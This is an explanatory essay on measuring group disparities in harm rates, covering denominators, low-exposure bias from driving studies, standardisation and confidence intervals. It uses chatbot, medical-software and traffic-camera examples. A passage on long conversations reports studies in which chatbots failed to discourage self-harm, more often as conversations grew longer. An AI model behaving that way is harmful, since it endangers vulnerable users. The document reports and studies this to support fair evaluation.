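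Something similar might work for AI. Suppose the housing office's chatbot vendor won't release its usage data, but the office keeps every complaint. Some complaints are about outages, which affect whoever is using the chatbot at the time. If older tenants make 10% of the complaints about outages and 30% of the complaints about harmful answers, their relative risk is 3. Older tenants may be reluctant to complain, but this cancels out if they are equally reluctant about both problems. It would not cancel out if they put up with outages and complained only when they lost money.

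### Testing for a gap with reports alone

Analysts often have reports of one harm and nothing to compare them with. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this situation in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. People who believe a system has harmed them send in reports, and the test checks whether a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the people who could have been harmed, such as everyone who applied for a loan.

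A large share of the reports could mean that the group suffers more harm, or that it reports each harm more readily. Dai and colleagues allow for the second possibility by setting a limit on over-reporting:

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of eligible people) ÷ limit on over-reporting

Suppose a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and 17.5% of the reports, so it reports 1.75 times as often per person as the average. If its reports per harm are at most 1.25 times the average, its rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The average includes the group itself, so its rate is at least about 1.47 times everyone else's.

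The test runs again after every new report. Testing dozens of groups that often will eventually turn up a gap due only to chance, so Dai and colleagues require stronger evidence than a single test would. In their trials, they kept the probability of ever wrongly flagging a group to 10% or less.

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They ran it on the reports in order of arrival, with a threshold of twice a group's share of vaccinated people. One version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. The result is impressive, although the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They could not test for differences by race because the reports don't record it.

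Even this test used a denominator that was partly a guess. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not by both together, so Dai and colleagues multiplied the two shares. That is accurate only if the ratio of men to women was the same at every age.

They also tried the test on 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders, looking for groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused more often. Nobody had collected reports, so they simulated them in three ways. In the least helpful version, the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, and one group's reports per harm were 2.7 times the average. This was far above any limit on over-reporting they had assumed, so the formula's guarantee did not cover that group. The test still mostly flagged groups with a truly higher risk, typically 1.5 to 1.8 times the average, but in one combination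 of settings the flagged groups' risk averaged only 1.05 times the overall average. With the highest threshold, some runs had flagged no groups after 40,000 reports.

The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of people, so it measures harm per user rather than per use. It would tend to flag a group that uses a chatbot twice as much as average, even if every answer were equally safe. It can also miss a group that underreports harm. If a group suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as often, its share of reports equals its share of people, and the test doesn't flag it.

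### Checking incident reports against compulsory records

If analysts knew what share of harms reached a database, they could correct for the missing ones. Aviation comes close to having that figure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the American aviation authority learns of about 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, through one main reporting system and at least ten others. The paper describes the AI databases as voluntary collections with little support from companies or governments.

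Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database barely correlate with California's compulsory reports of self-driving crashes. Abraham and colleagues also checked whether the two sources show the same broad pattern. They define six phases that a type of incident can pass through, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". For each source separately, they assigned every month to a phase based on how many incidents there were and whether the number was rising.

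The two sets of phases agreed in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, although that period has only 74. The phases could not have matched in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents in them while the state's records had at least one collision every month. All 13 matches were in the other 39 months.

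California's phases are also an imperfect standard, because they are based on the number of collisions, not collisions per mile. A month of "rapid expansion" may just have had more cars on the road. The comparison shows that the database can't recover the pattern of collisions, and the pattern of collisions per mile would be harder to recover.

Abraham and colleagues had more success reading the reports than counting them. They could tell from the places and companies mentioned when Waymo first appeared on California's roads, when its rival Cruise arrived in 2022 and when Cruise stopped in October 2023. The monthly counts had largely missed these changes in exposure.

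## When dividing by exposure misleads

Dividing crashes by miles driven can mislead even when every mile is counted correctly. Comparing drivers by crashes per mile works only if someone who drives twice as far should have twice as many crashes. In most data on drivers, crashes rise much more slowly than that, so people who drive little tend to have high rates per mile. Road researchers call this low-mileage bias. The same problem with any measure of exposure is called low-exposure bias.

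### The curve between miles and crashes

Suppose a driver's yearly crashes grow with the square root of the miles driven, and someone who drives 16,000 miles a year has one crash every ten years.

| Miles a year | Crashes a year | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | 6.25 |

The first driver has half as many crashes in a quarter of the miles, so the rate per mile is double. But both drivers are on the same curve of crashes against miles driven, so if they swapped mileages they would also swap crash rates.

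The real curve may be even flatter. Maycock, Lockwood and Lester (1991), in *The Accident Liability of Car Drivers*, asked British drivers about their accidents over the previous three years, most of which injured nobody. Among the 13,519 drivers with complete answers, accidents rose with mileage to the power of about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for a square root and 1 for strict proportion. On that curve, someone who drives four times as far as another driver has about 1.5 times as many accidents, so the person who drives less has 2.7 times the accident rate per mile.

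When the curve is this flat, dividing by miles can reverse a comparison between groups. In the highest socio-economic group in the survey, men reported 0.165 accidents a year and drove 10,970 miles, while women reported 0.099 and drove 5,340. That is 15.0 accidents per million miles for men and 18.5 for women, which makes women look 23% more dangerous. But based on the curve, the men's extra miles would give them only about 1.2 times as many accidents as the women, and they reported 1.7 times as many. In Maycock and colleagues' full model, which also allows for age, experience, darkness and type of road, men with ten years' driving experience have about 12% more accidents than women with the same experience and mileage. The slightly higher crash rate per mile that Li, Braver and Chen found for American women may be partly due to the same bias.

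Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, written at California's motor vehicle department, explained the curve by where people drive. People with low mileages do much of their driving on congested city streets, while people with high mileages do most of theirs on freeways, where driving is simpler. Janke noted that crashes per mile were 2.75 times as frequent off the freeways as on them. Suppose two people drive equally well, but one drives 4,000 miles a year on city streets and the other drives the same 4,000 plus 12,000 on freeways. With Janke's ratio, the second has 2.1 times as many crashes on four times the distance, which is close to the doubling that the square-root curve gives.

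Researchers disagree about how much of the curve this explains. Maycock and colleagues asked drivers what share of their mileage was on each type of road, and including the answers barely changed the power of 0.28. But *Characteristics and risk of drivers with low annual distance driven* attributes the high risk per kilometre of older people who drive little to their mainly urban trips. People who drive little may also get less practice, or people who drive badly may choose to drive less. If the last explanation is right, part of the high rate per mile is a real difference in safety, and an analyst shouldn't remove it.

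### Older drivers

The bias matters most for older drivers, because many licensing authorities take their high crash rates per mile as a reason to retest them. Langford, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *A Re-assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk*, surveyed 905 New Zealand drivers aged about 80 or over.

| Distance driven per week | Drivers who crashed in two years | Drivers in crashes per 10 million km |
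|---|---|---|
| 20 km or less | 11.8% | 568 |
| 21–50 km | 10.2% | 281 |
| 51–100 km | 12.0% | 153 |
| 101–200 km | 12.1% | 78 |
| More than 200 km | 15.9% | 61 |

The rate per kilometre is nine times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, yet people in the top row were slightly less likely to have crashed. The ninefold gap therefore comes entirely from the denominator, which was partly a guess. The 568 comes from assuming that everyone in the top row drove exactly 20 km a week, the most the row allows. If they averaged 10 km, their rate would be twice as high.

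One remedy is to compare people who drive similar distances. Langford and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 47,502 Dutch drivers that did this. Most drivers aged 75 and over were safer than younger people who drove the same distance each year. Only the oldest drivers with low mileages, just over a tenth of the older drivers surveyed, showed any rise in crashes, and it was small enough to be due to chance. Langford and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't justify restricting all older drivers, but acknowledge that some older people drive less because they feel their driving is getting worse, so the few who drive very little may deserve attention.

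Staplin, Gish and Joyce objected in 2008 that these studies relied on drivers' own estimates of their mileage, which often disagreed with their odometers. If someone drives 6,000 km a year and reports 3,000, their crash rate per kilometre doubles and they also move into the low-mileage group. *Older driver estimates of driving exposure compared to in-vehicle data* checked the answers of 159 drivers aged 70 or over against recorders in their cars and found that 45.3% had chosen the wrong distance band. Those who misjudged in the lowest band consistently underestimated their distance, and those in the high band overestimated it. Both errors would make the curve look flatter than it is.

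The objection explains only part of the bias. When researchers reanalyzed an early study's data using odometer readings, the bias shrank but remained. A later American study recorded 802 older drivers' trips with instruments in their cars. Those who drove fewer than about 3,000 miles a year still had a significantly higher crash rate per mile than those who drove more.

### Adjusting with a formula

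Regev, Rolison and Moutari (2018), in *Crash risk by driver age, gender, and time of day*, tried to remove the bias with a formula rather than matching. Using British police records from 2002 to 2012, they compared the usual rate, crashes per trip, with an adjusted risk that does not change as exposure grows. The table shows men's risk of a fatal single-car crash, with men aged 60 to 69 set at 1.

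| Age | Crashes per trip | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 17–20 | 18.6 | 1.79 |
| 21–29 | 8.5 | 2.54 |
| 30–39 | 3.9 | 2.44 |
| 40–49 | 2.0 | 1.79 |

For men, the peak moves from the teens to the twenties. For women, it moves to the thirties, and the youngest women come out slightly safer than women in their sixties, although the younger group's risk per trip is 18.8 times as high.

This adjustment almost certainly goes too far for teenagers. The formula treats a group as having low exposure if its members make few trips or if the group has few members. Men aged 17 to 20 made about 610 trips a year each, only 14% fewer than men in their sixties. The younger group is small partly because it covers four years of age while most of the others cover nine or ten. The number of drivers in a group doesn't affect how dangerous each driver is, and the same young men could get a different adjusted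 risk if the researchers drew the age bands differently.

The paper's counts also allow a comparison per driver, without using trips. Men aged 17 to 20 were in fatal single-car crashes at about 20 times the rate of men in their sixties. Low-exposure bias can't explain that gap, because the calculation doesn't divide by exposure. Regev and colleagues note that some other methods, including quasi-induced exposure, also find the highest risk among drivers in their twenties and thirties, and they don't argue against restrictions on young drivers. But calculating the rate per person first is a simple check on any adjustment of this kind.

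### First uses and long conversations

Harms from AI could follow a similar curve if most of them happen while people are learning to use a system. A group with many beginners would then have a high rate of harm per query, just as low-mileage drivers have a high rate of crashes per mile. If harms instead build up over long conversations, they would rise faster than use, and heavy users would have the higher rate per query.

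The evidence on beginners is indirect because it measures success, not harm. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points among people doing the same kind of task. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. Anthropic thinks people may learn with practice, but notes that early users may have been more skilled to begin with and that people who gave up are missing from the data.

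Data on the same people over time suggest that most of the gap comes from who they are. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. Those who became heavy users differed from light users from the start. Individuals' task completion improved by only 0–2% over time, about a tenth of the difference between heavy and light users. Completion is a rough measure, since in many "incomplete" conversations the user had no clear task. Still, if light users have more trouble per query because of who they are, encouraging them to practise won't close the gap.

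There is stronger evidence that long conversations are more dangerous. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and tested how current models would reply at each point. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also found that concerning behaviour generally increased with each turn in simulated conversations, although in some it rose and then fell.

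Both studies chose vulnerable users, real or simulated, so the increase may be smaller in ordinary use. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses by 50% in the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The curve can therefore change between model versions.

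Suppose a chatbot gives 1 harmful answer per 1,000 messages in the first 20 messages of a conversation and 3 per 1,000 after that. Adults have conversations of 20 messages and teenagers have conversations of 100. The overall rate is 1 per 1,000 for adults and 2.6 for teenagers, even though both groups face the same risk at the same point in a conversation. Calculating separate rates for messages 1 to 20 and for later messages would show that the model doesn't treat teenagers worse. Teenagers would still receive 13 times as many harmful answers per conversation, so better safeguards in long conversations would help them most.

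Failures can also make conversations longer. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), which examines chatbot transcripts together with users' reports about them, participants reported failures in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% of those with a single prompt. Some people presumably asked again because the first answer was bad. The ranking also depends on the denominator. If the longer conversations averaged five prompts, they would have had 6 failures per 100 prompts, half the rate of the single-prompt ones.

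### When miles and queries differ

A rate per mile also treats every mile as equally risky. Maycock and colleagues found that accidents were 2.6 times as likely in the dark as in daylight, after allowing for mileage, age, experience and type of road. If one group does 40% of its driving in the dark and another does 10%, the first will have 1.4 times as many accidents per mile even if the groups are otherwise identical.

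Stratification means calculating a separate rate for each condition, such as day and night. Regev and colleagues' counts of trips and fatal single-car crashes are detailed enough to do this for men aged 17 to 20 and 60 to 69.

| Time of day | Young men's trips | Older men's trips | Rate ratio per trip, young to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 67% | 84% | 10 |
| Evening | 19% | 10% | 18 |
| Night | 14% | 5% | 21 |
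| All times | 100% | 100% | 23 |

(The overall ratio is 23 here and 18.6 in the earlier table because Regev and colleagues estimated theirs with a regression on yearly figures.)

The overall ratio is higher than the ratio at any time of day. Young men have a higher rate than older men at every hour, and they also make more of their trips at night, when the rate is higher for both groups. Standardisation separates the two effects by giving both groups the same mix of conditions:

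standardised rate = sum over conditions of (share of exposure in the standard mix × the group's rate in that condition)

If young men kept their own rates but spread their trips over the day as older men do, the ratio would fall from 23 to 14. Time of day therefore explains a good part of the gap, but most of it remains. The evening ratio is the least reliable because older men had only about two evening crashes.

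Now suppose the housing office sorts tenants' chatbot questions into simple ones, such as when the rent is due, and complicated ones, such as who should pay for a repair.

| | Younger tenants | Older tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harms from simple questions | 8 | 4 |
| Complicated questions | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Harms from complicated questions | 10 | 48 |
| Harms per 1,000 questions overall | 1.8 | 5.2 |

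Older tenants have 2.9 times the rate of harm overall, but twice the rate for simple questions and only 1.2 times the rate for complicated ones. Most of the overall gap arises because more of their questions are complicated. The size of the remaining gap depends on which mix of simple and complicated questions the analyst uses as the standard.

| Mix applied to both groups | Younger tenants | Older tenants | Rate ratio |
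|---|---|---|---|
| Younger tenants' mix (80% simple) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Both groups together (50% simple) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Older tenants' mix (20% simple) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

All three ratios are correct, so the analyst should choose the mix before calculating the rates to avoid picking the most convenient one. Unlike any single ratio, the separate rates also show that the chatbot's simple answers need the most attention if the aim is to treat the two groups alike.

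Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, faced this problem when they tested software sold by their company, Anterior. The software reads patients' records and recommends whether an American health insurer should approve a treatment in advance or send the case to a person for review. Different groups need different treatments, which come under different guidelines, so the researchers adjusted for the guideline when they compared error rates. Among 7,166 cases, the differences by sex and age were too small to matter by their standard of five percentage points. The samples were too small to reach a conclusion about race.

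Selvaraj and colleagues count wrong approvals and unnecessary reviews together as errors. A wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, whereas an unnecessary review can delay a patient's treatment. Two groups with the same overall error rate could therefore face different treatment delays, and adjusting for the guideline wouldn't reveal the difference.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends calculating weighted comparisons of this kind alongside the plain results for each group. This is sensible because the plain rate measures what people experienced and the weighted one helps explain it.

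### Avoided and imposed exposure

Sometimes the difference in exposure is itself part of the harm. People who abandon a service because it fails them drop out of a rate per use, just as people who give up cycling out of fear drop out of a rate per mile. According to the RAC Foundation's British report *Gender Differences in the Behaviour of Older Drivers* (2018), older women are more likely than older men to avoid driving situations they find unpleasant, and they drive less in the dark. Giving up night driving should lower their crash rate per mile, but the rate could rise if they are left with short trips on busy streets. In either case, the rate would not show how much travel they had lost.

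Avoidance can hide a failing chatbot even more completely. Suppose 1,000 of the housing office's tenants speak mainly Somali. In the first year they ask 5,000 questions and get 50 harmful answers, or 10 per 1,000 questions, compared with 2 per 1,000 for everyone else. By the second year, 800 of them have given up. The other 200, who write English well, ask 1,000 questions and get 2 harmful answers. The group's rate per question now equals everyone else's, and harms per Somali-speaking tenant have fallen by 96%. Both rates look much better, although the chatbot hasn't changed and most of the group no longer uses it.

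To catch this, the office would need to follow everyone who tries the chatbot, including those who leave, and ask where they now get help. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed the chat logs of 7,955 people and found that how someone explored a chatbot early on was strongly correlated with whether they kept using it. The correlation doesn't show that bad first conversations drive people away, but it suggests looking at the first few conversations for reasons people leave.

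Other people can't reduce their exposure. A patient whose insurer uses automated approval doesn't choose the system, and a chronic illness may require many approvals a year. If the software sends 5% of straightforward requests for unnecessary review, someone with 12 such requests a year can expect 0.6 delays and someone with one can expect 0.05, although the error rate per request is the same for both. Similarly, a false-alert rate per face scanned doesn't reflect where police place their cameras. Calculating exposure per person as a separate part of the rate, as in the decomposition formula, shows these differences.

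### Whether to adjust

The measured gap between two groups can reverse depending on what researchers adjust for. *Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2023) compared 133,174 Black and 556,331 white patients admitted to 432 American hospitals with conditions such as a burst appendix. After surgery, Black patients had a 7% lower risk of death, complications or a long stay. But they were also younger on average, and when the researchers adjusted for age, health and other characteristics, Black patients did worse. Most of this gap disappeared when they compared patients within the same hospital.

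Adjusting is useful because the plain rate can hide a disparity as well as exaggerate one. Without adjusting for age, the hospitals would seem to serve Black patients slightly better. Adjustment also helps locate a problem. The comparison within hospitals suggests that differences between hospitals matter more than differences in treatment within each hospital, so improving the worse hospitals would probably do more good than retraining surgeons everywhere.

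An adjustment can remove the unfairness that the analyst set out to measure. If Black patients more often end up in worse hospitals, they are more likely to suffer complications, and comparing patients only within hospitals leaves this out. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish "allowable" characteristics, such as age and sex, from "non-allowable" ones, such as type of insurance, which reflect social disadvantage. An analyst who wants to know whether a group is worse off should adjust only for the first kind. Adjusting for the second kind can help explain a gap, but doesn't show that there is none.

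The same distinction applies to exposure. An analyst might reasonably adjust for the difficulty of tenants' questions if the difficulty comes from the tenants, but not if the housing office makes its rules harder to follow for one group. Adjusting for the language of each question would more clearly mislead, because the Somali speakers' fivefold rate would count as a feature of Somali questions and the gap between the groups would disappear from the results. The adjustment might also be impossible, since it requires other tenants who ask questions in Somali as a comparison group.

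## Reporting the result so that others can check it

The question, the denominator, the exposure estimate and the adjustment can each change a rate ratio, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which of them produced it. Anyone who publishes a disparity figure should therefore give the counts and exposures, so that others can redo the division. They should also say how uncertain the figure is, since small numbers of harms and estimated exposure cause most of the uncertainty.

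### Intervals for a rate and a rate ratio

Even a complete count of harms is uncertain. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* that the number of deaths in a year is one of many totals that could have arisen in the same circumstances. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. If we could rerun the year many times and calculate an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

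Kegler (2007), in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*, gives a version that needs only a calculator. Divide the rate by a factor F to get the bottom of the interval, and multiply by F to get the top:

F = e^(1.96 × √(1/harms))

Here e is 2.718. For a rate ratio, the method is the same, but the sum under the square root has a term for each group:

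F = e^(1.96 × √(1/harms in one group + 1/harms in the other))

Suppose the city with the benefits chatbot lacks the resources to trace what happened after every query, so its staff check a random 4% of the year's queries.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries checked | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| Harms found | 48 | 16 |
| Harms per 1,000 queries | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.7 | 2.5 to 6.5 |

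The rate ratio of B to A is 2. For its 95% interval, 1/16 + 1/48 is 0.083, its square root is 0.289, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.566. F is then e^0.566, or 1.76, so the interval runs from 2 ÷ 1.76 = 1.14 to 2 × 1.76 = 3.52. Group B probably fares worse per query, with a rate anywhere from 14% higher than group A's to about three and a half times as high.

The two groups' intervals overlap slightly, between 2.5 and 2.7, but Kochanek and colleagues warn that two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Calculating the interval for the ratio is safer than comparing the groups' intervals.

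The formulas are approximations and become less accurate as the counts get smaller. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) describes an exact method and applies it to two groups with similar time at risk, with 2 events in the first and 9 in the second. The ratio of their rates is 0.21, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.00, so the first group's risk could be anywhere from a fiftieth of the second's to equal to it.

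Both formulas also assume that harms happen independently. In 25 murder-suicides that Kegler studied, 31 victims were under 21, and allowing for the six double killings made the interval 19% wider. In simulations with more clustering, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only about 85% of the time.

Chatbots can easily produce clusters of harms, since they may give the same wrong answer to many people. To account for this, Kegler replaces 1/harms with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the square of the number of harms. If eight of group B's 16 harms came from one wrong deadline, the new term is (8² + 8 × 1²) ÷ 16², or 0.28 instead of 0.06. The interval for the rate ratio then runs from 0.68 to 5.87, and the city can no longer say which group fares worse.

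### When the exposure is an estimate

So far the city has known how many queries each group sent. Suppose instead that staff learn a person's group only when contacting them about a harm, and that the city estimates group B's queries from a survey, with a standard error of 25%. Kochanek and colleagues allow for this kind of error in death rates by adding its square, here 0.25², to the terms under the square root. If we treat the count of group A's queries as exact, the interval for the ratio widens to 0.95–4.23.

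The city would do better to spend money on a larger survey than on checking more queries. Even if staff traced every query and found all 1,600 of the year's harms, the interval would be 1.21 to 3.31 with the survey estimate of exposure, compared with 1.79 to 2.24 with exact exposure.

Uncertainty in the miles travelled can make a rate's interval very wide. Raifman and Choma estimate 33.71 deaths per 100 million miles for Black cyclists, with an interval from 21.84 to 73.83. Their three years of data contain roughly 350 deaths of Black cyclists. If the miles were exact, that many deaths would give an interval of about 30 to 37, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the miles. Anyone who quotes the estimate that this rate is 4.5 times the white rate should add that the interval runs from 2.9 to 9.8 times. Raifman and Choma conclude only that Black cyclists seem to be at higher risk than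 white cyclists, and they decline to compare the other groups' cycling rates.

### Ratios and gaps

A rate ratio measures the relative gap between two groups, and a rate difference measures the absolute gap. When two gaps are compared, one can be larger by ratio and the other by difference. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 photographs of faces to eight AI models that can interpret images, asked questions such as whether the person looked sick, and counted how often each model gave an adverse answer.

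| Model and groups, healthcare questions | Lower rate | Higher rate | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, Asian and Black faces | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2, women's and men's faces | 46.2% | 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

A company that wanted to look fair could report the absolute gap for InternVL3 (0.8 percentage points) and the ratio for Llama (1.3). In 1,000 answers about each group, InternVL3 would give Black faces 8 more adverse answers than Asian faces, and Llama would give men 118 more than women. Reporting both measures, as Khazaie and colleagues do, is sensible because the absolute gap better indicates how many people a disparity affects, while the ratio better indicates how unequally a model treats them.

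The ratio also depends on whether we count adverse answers or all the others. InternVL3 gave no adverse answer 99.9% of the time for Asian faces and 99.1% of the time for Black faces, a ratio of only 1.01. The difference is 0.8 percentage points whichever we count.

The ninefold ratio is shaky. The test set has 171 Asian faces, and six of the healthcare questions have an adverse answer, so the 0.1% rate for Asian faces is about one adverse answer out of 1,026. For Black faces it is about 19 out of 2,118. One more adverse answer about an Asian face would have halved the ratio, and Fay's exact method gives an interval for the ratio from about 1.5 to 380, even if we treat every answer as independent. Khazaie and colleagues also compared the highest and lowest of five racial groups, which makes a large ratio more likely by chance. They acknowledge that they give no intervals.

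A report should also include the rates, because a table of gaps alone can rank the worst model first. On questions about a person's role or status that a face can't answer, Llama 3.2 did worst of the eight models, guessing 99.0% of the time instead of choosing "cannot tell". It also had the smallest gap between groups, at 0.7 points.

Absolute gaps need intervals too. In the city's sample, the gap between groups B and A is 2 harms per 1,000 queries, and the usual approximate interval runs from −0.04 to 4.04, which barely includes zero. The interval for the ratio excludes 1. The two intervals disagree because 16 harms are too few for either approximation to be reliable. The city should describe the disparity as likely but unproven, and print both intervals.

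### A result that the data could not settle

Selvaraj and colleagues handled weak evidence well in their evaluation of Anterior's software for approving medical treatment. They set a tolerance band of five percentage points either way in advance. An interval entirely inside that band would mean no meaningful disparity, one entirely outside it would mean a disparity, and anything else would be inconclusive. They also calculated each comparison's power, its chance of detecting a real five-point difference, and wanted at least 80%.

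| Groups compared | Error rates | Interval for the difference, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 100% |
| Lower and higher socio-economic status | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 88% |
| Non-white and white | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 51% |

The interval for race barely fits inside the band, and the power is only slightly above 50%. When the researchers adjusted for the medical guideline and the patient's sex, the interval became −4.72 to 5.50, which extends outside the band. They called the result for race inconclusive, although they could have cited the small difference in error rates and declared the software fair.

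The five-point band is wide, however. Software with error rates of 6% for one group and 10.9% for another would pass, although the second rate is 1.8 times the first. The findings for sex and age would hold even with a two-point band, because their intervals would fit inside it. For race, the 6.7% represents about 11 errors among 164 non-white patients. The formula for a rate ratio gives an interval from about 0.5 to 1.8, so non-white patients might have half as many errors per case as white patients or nearly twice as many.

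Missing labels are a further problem, because the researchers took each patient's race from the clinical notes and found none in 87% of cases. If doctors mention race more often for some kinds of patients, the patients with a label may not resemble those without one. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the data are a biased sample, unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened. A report should at least state how many people have no label and why.

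*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as unresolved when its sample is too small to confirm a disparity. The analyst can collect more data or pool small groups, though pooling can hide differences between them. If there is reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how its operators have behaved. For example, if Anterior's software used a patient's postcode to decide which cases to escalate, that would be concerning whatever the 164 cases showed.

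### When to decline to give a rate

Some rates are too uncertain to publish. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) sets out the US health statistics agency's rules. The agency withholds a rate if the numerator or the denominator rests on fewer than 10 observations, or if the confidence interval is wider than 160% of the rate.

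These rules would exclude the InternVL3 rate for Asian faces, which rests on about one answer. The rate for Black cyclists would narrowly pass, since its interval is 154% as wide as the rate. Raifman and Choma withheld cycling rates for darkness and for large urban areas, where they had fewer than 200 Black respondents. Mengesha and colleagues stop estimating exposure when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, and an estimate that uncertain would fail any such test.

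The thresholds are conventions. The same agency used to require at least 20 deaths, a limit that Kochanek and colleagues call "convenient, if somewhat arbitrary". Parker and colleagues let an analyst publish an important rate that fails the test if the analyst can justify doing so and adds a footnote marking the rate as unreliable.

Leaving a group out of a table without comment is worse than either course, because readers may assume that it has no problem. The analyst can list the group, say that the data are too sparse to calculate a rate, and give the number of harms. Very small counts can identify people, so the agency withholds many counts below 10. In those cases, it is usually enough to report "fewer than 10".

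### Showing more than one denominator

One denominator is enough unless the groups differ in exposure per head or readers have different decisions to make. In either case, the report should show several. For the benefits chatbot, that means reporting the three full-year rates worked out earlier, with gaps and intervals.

| Harms per | Group A | Group B | Gap, B minus A | Rate ratio, B to A (95% interval) |
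|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 residents | 12 | 4 | −8 | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| 1,000 users | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| 1,000 queries | 2 | 4 | +2 | 2.00 (1.79 to 2.24) |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance can't explain why the three ratios differ. More data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't bring the ratios closer together.

The chatbot's vendor would presumably prefer the middle row, and a campaigner for group B would prefer the bottom one. Each could quote a correct figure with a narrow interval. Similarly, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that researchers who split a scale, such as one for pain, into "better" and "worse" can bias a trial by choosing the cut-off that makes the treatments look most different. It advises them to plan from the outset to test other cut-offs.

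An analyst can write down the question and the main denominator before seeing any rates, preferably somewhere public, and list the alternative denominators to use afterwards. The report should give the main rate first, with the alternatives beside it. If the planned exposure data turn out not to exist, the report should say what replaced them. Ideally, the alternatives should include the denominator that the system's harshest critic would choose.

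### A checklist

Any report of a disparity should include six things. The last column lists them for the city's 4% sample.

| Item | What to state | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is at risk of what, and over what period | Among queries from each group, how many cost the resident money in a year? |
| Numerator | What counts as one harm, who found the harms, and how many there were | Losses that staff confirmed: 48 in group A, 16 in group B |
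| Denominator | The unit, the amount, and whether someone counted or estimated it | Queries checked, counted from the log: 24,000 and 4,000 |
| Source of group labels | Who assigned them, whether harms and exposure use the same method, and how many are missing | Account records, for harms and queries alike; none missing |
| Intervals | One for each rate, and one for the ratio or the gap | 1.5 to 2.7 and 2.5 to 6.5 per 1,000; ratio 2.0 (1.1 to 3.5) |
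| Another denominator | What the comparison would show with a different one | Per user, no gap; per resident, group B has a third of group A's rate |

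## Speed cameras and self-driving cars

Two studies of Chicago's traffic cameras seem to disagree because they used different denominators. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ZIP codes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared ticketed drivers with everyone driving on the same roads, and found that Black drivers' share of the tickets was only slightly above their share of the traffic.

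### Tickets per household

ProPublica analysed about 3.1 million speeding and red-light tickets that Chicago residents received from 2015 to 2019. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of the city's households and 38% of the tickets, about four per household over the five years. Majority-Hispanic ZIP codes had more than three per household, and majority-white ones fewer than two.

ProPublica used households because nobody had a reliable count of motorists or vehicles by ZIP code for those years. The resulting rate is close to a per-capita rate, since it includes households with no car. It shows how many tickets an area receives for its number of households, but not whether residents speed more readily, drive further or use roads where everyone speeds.

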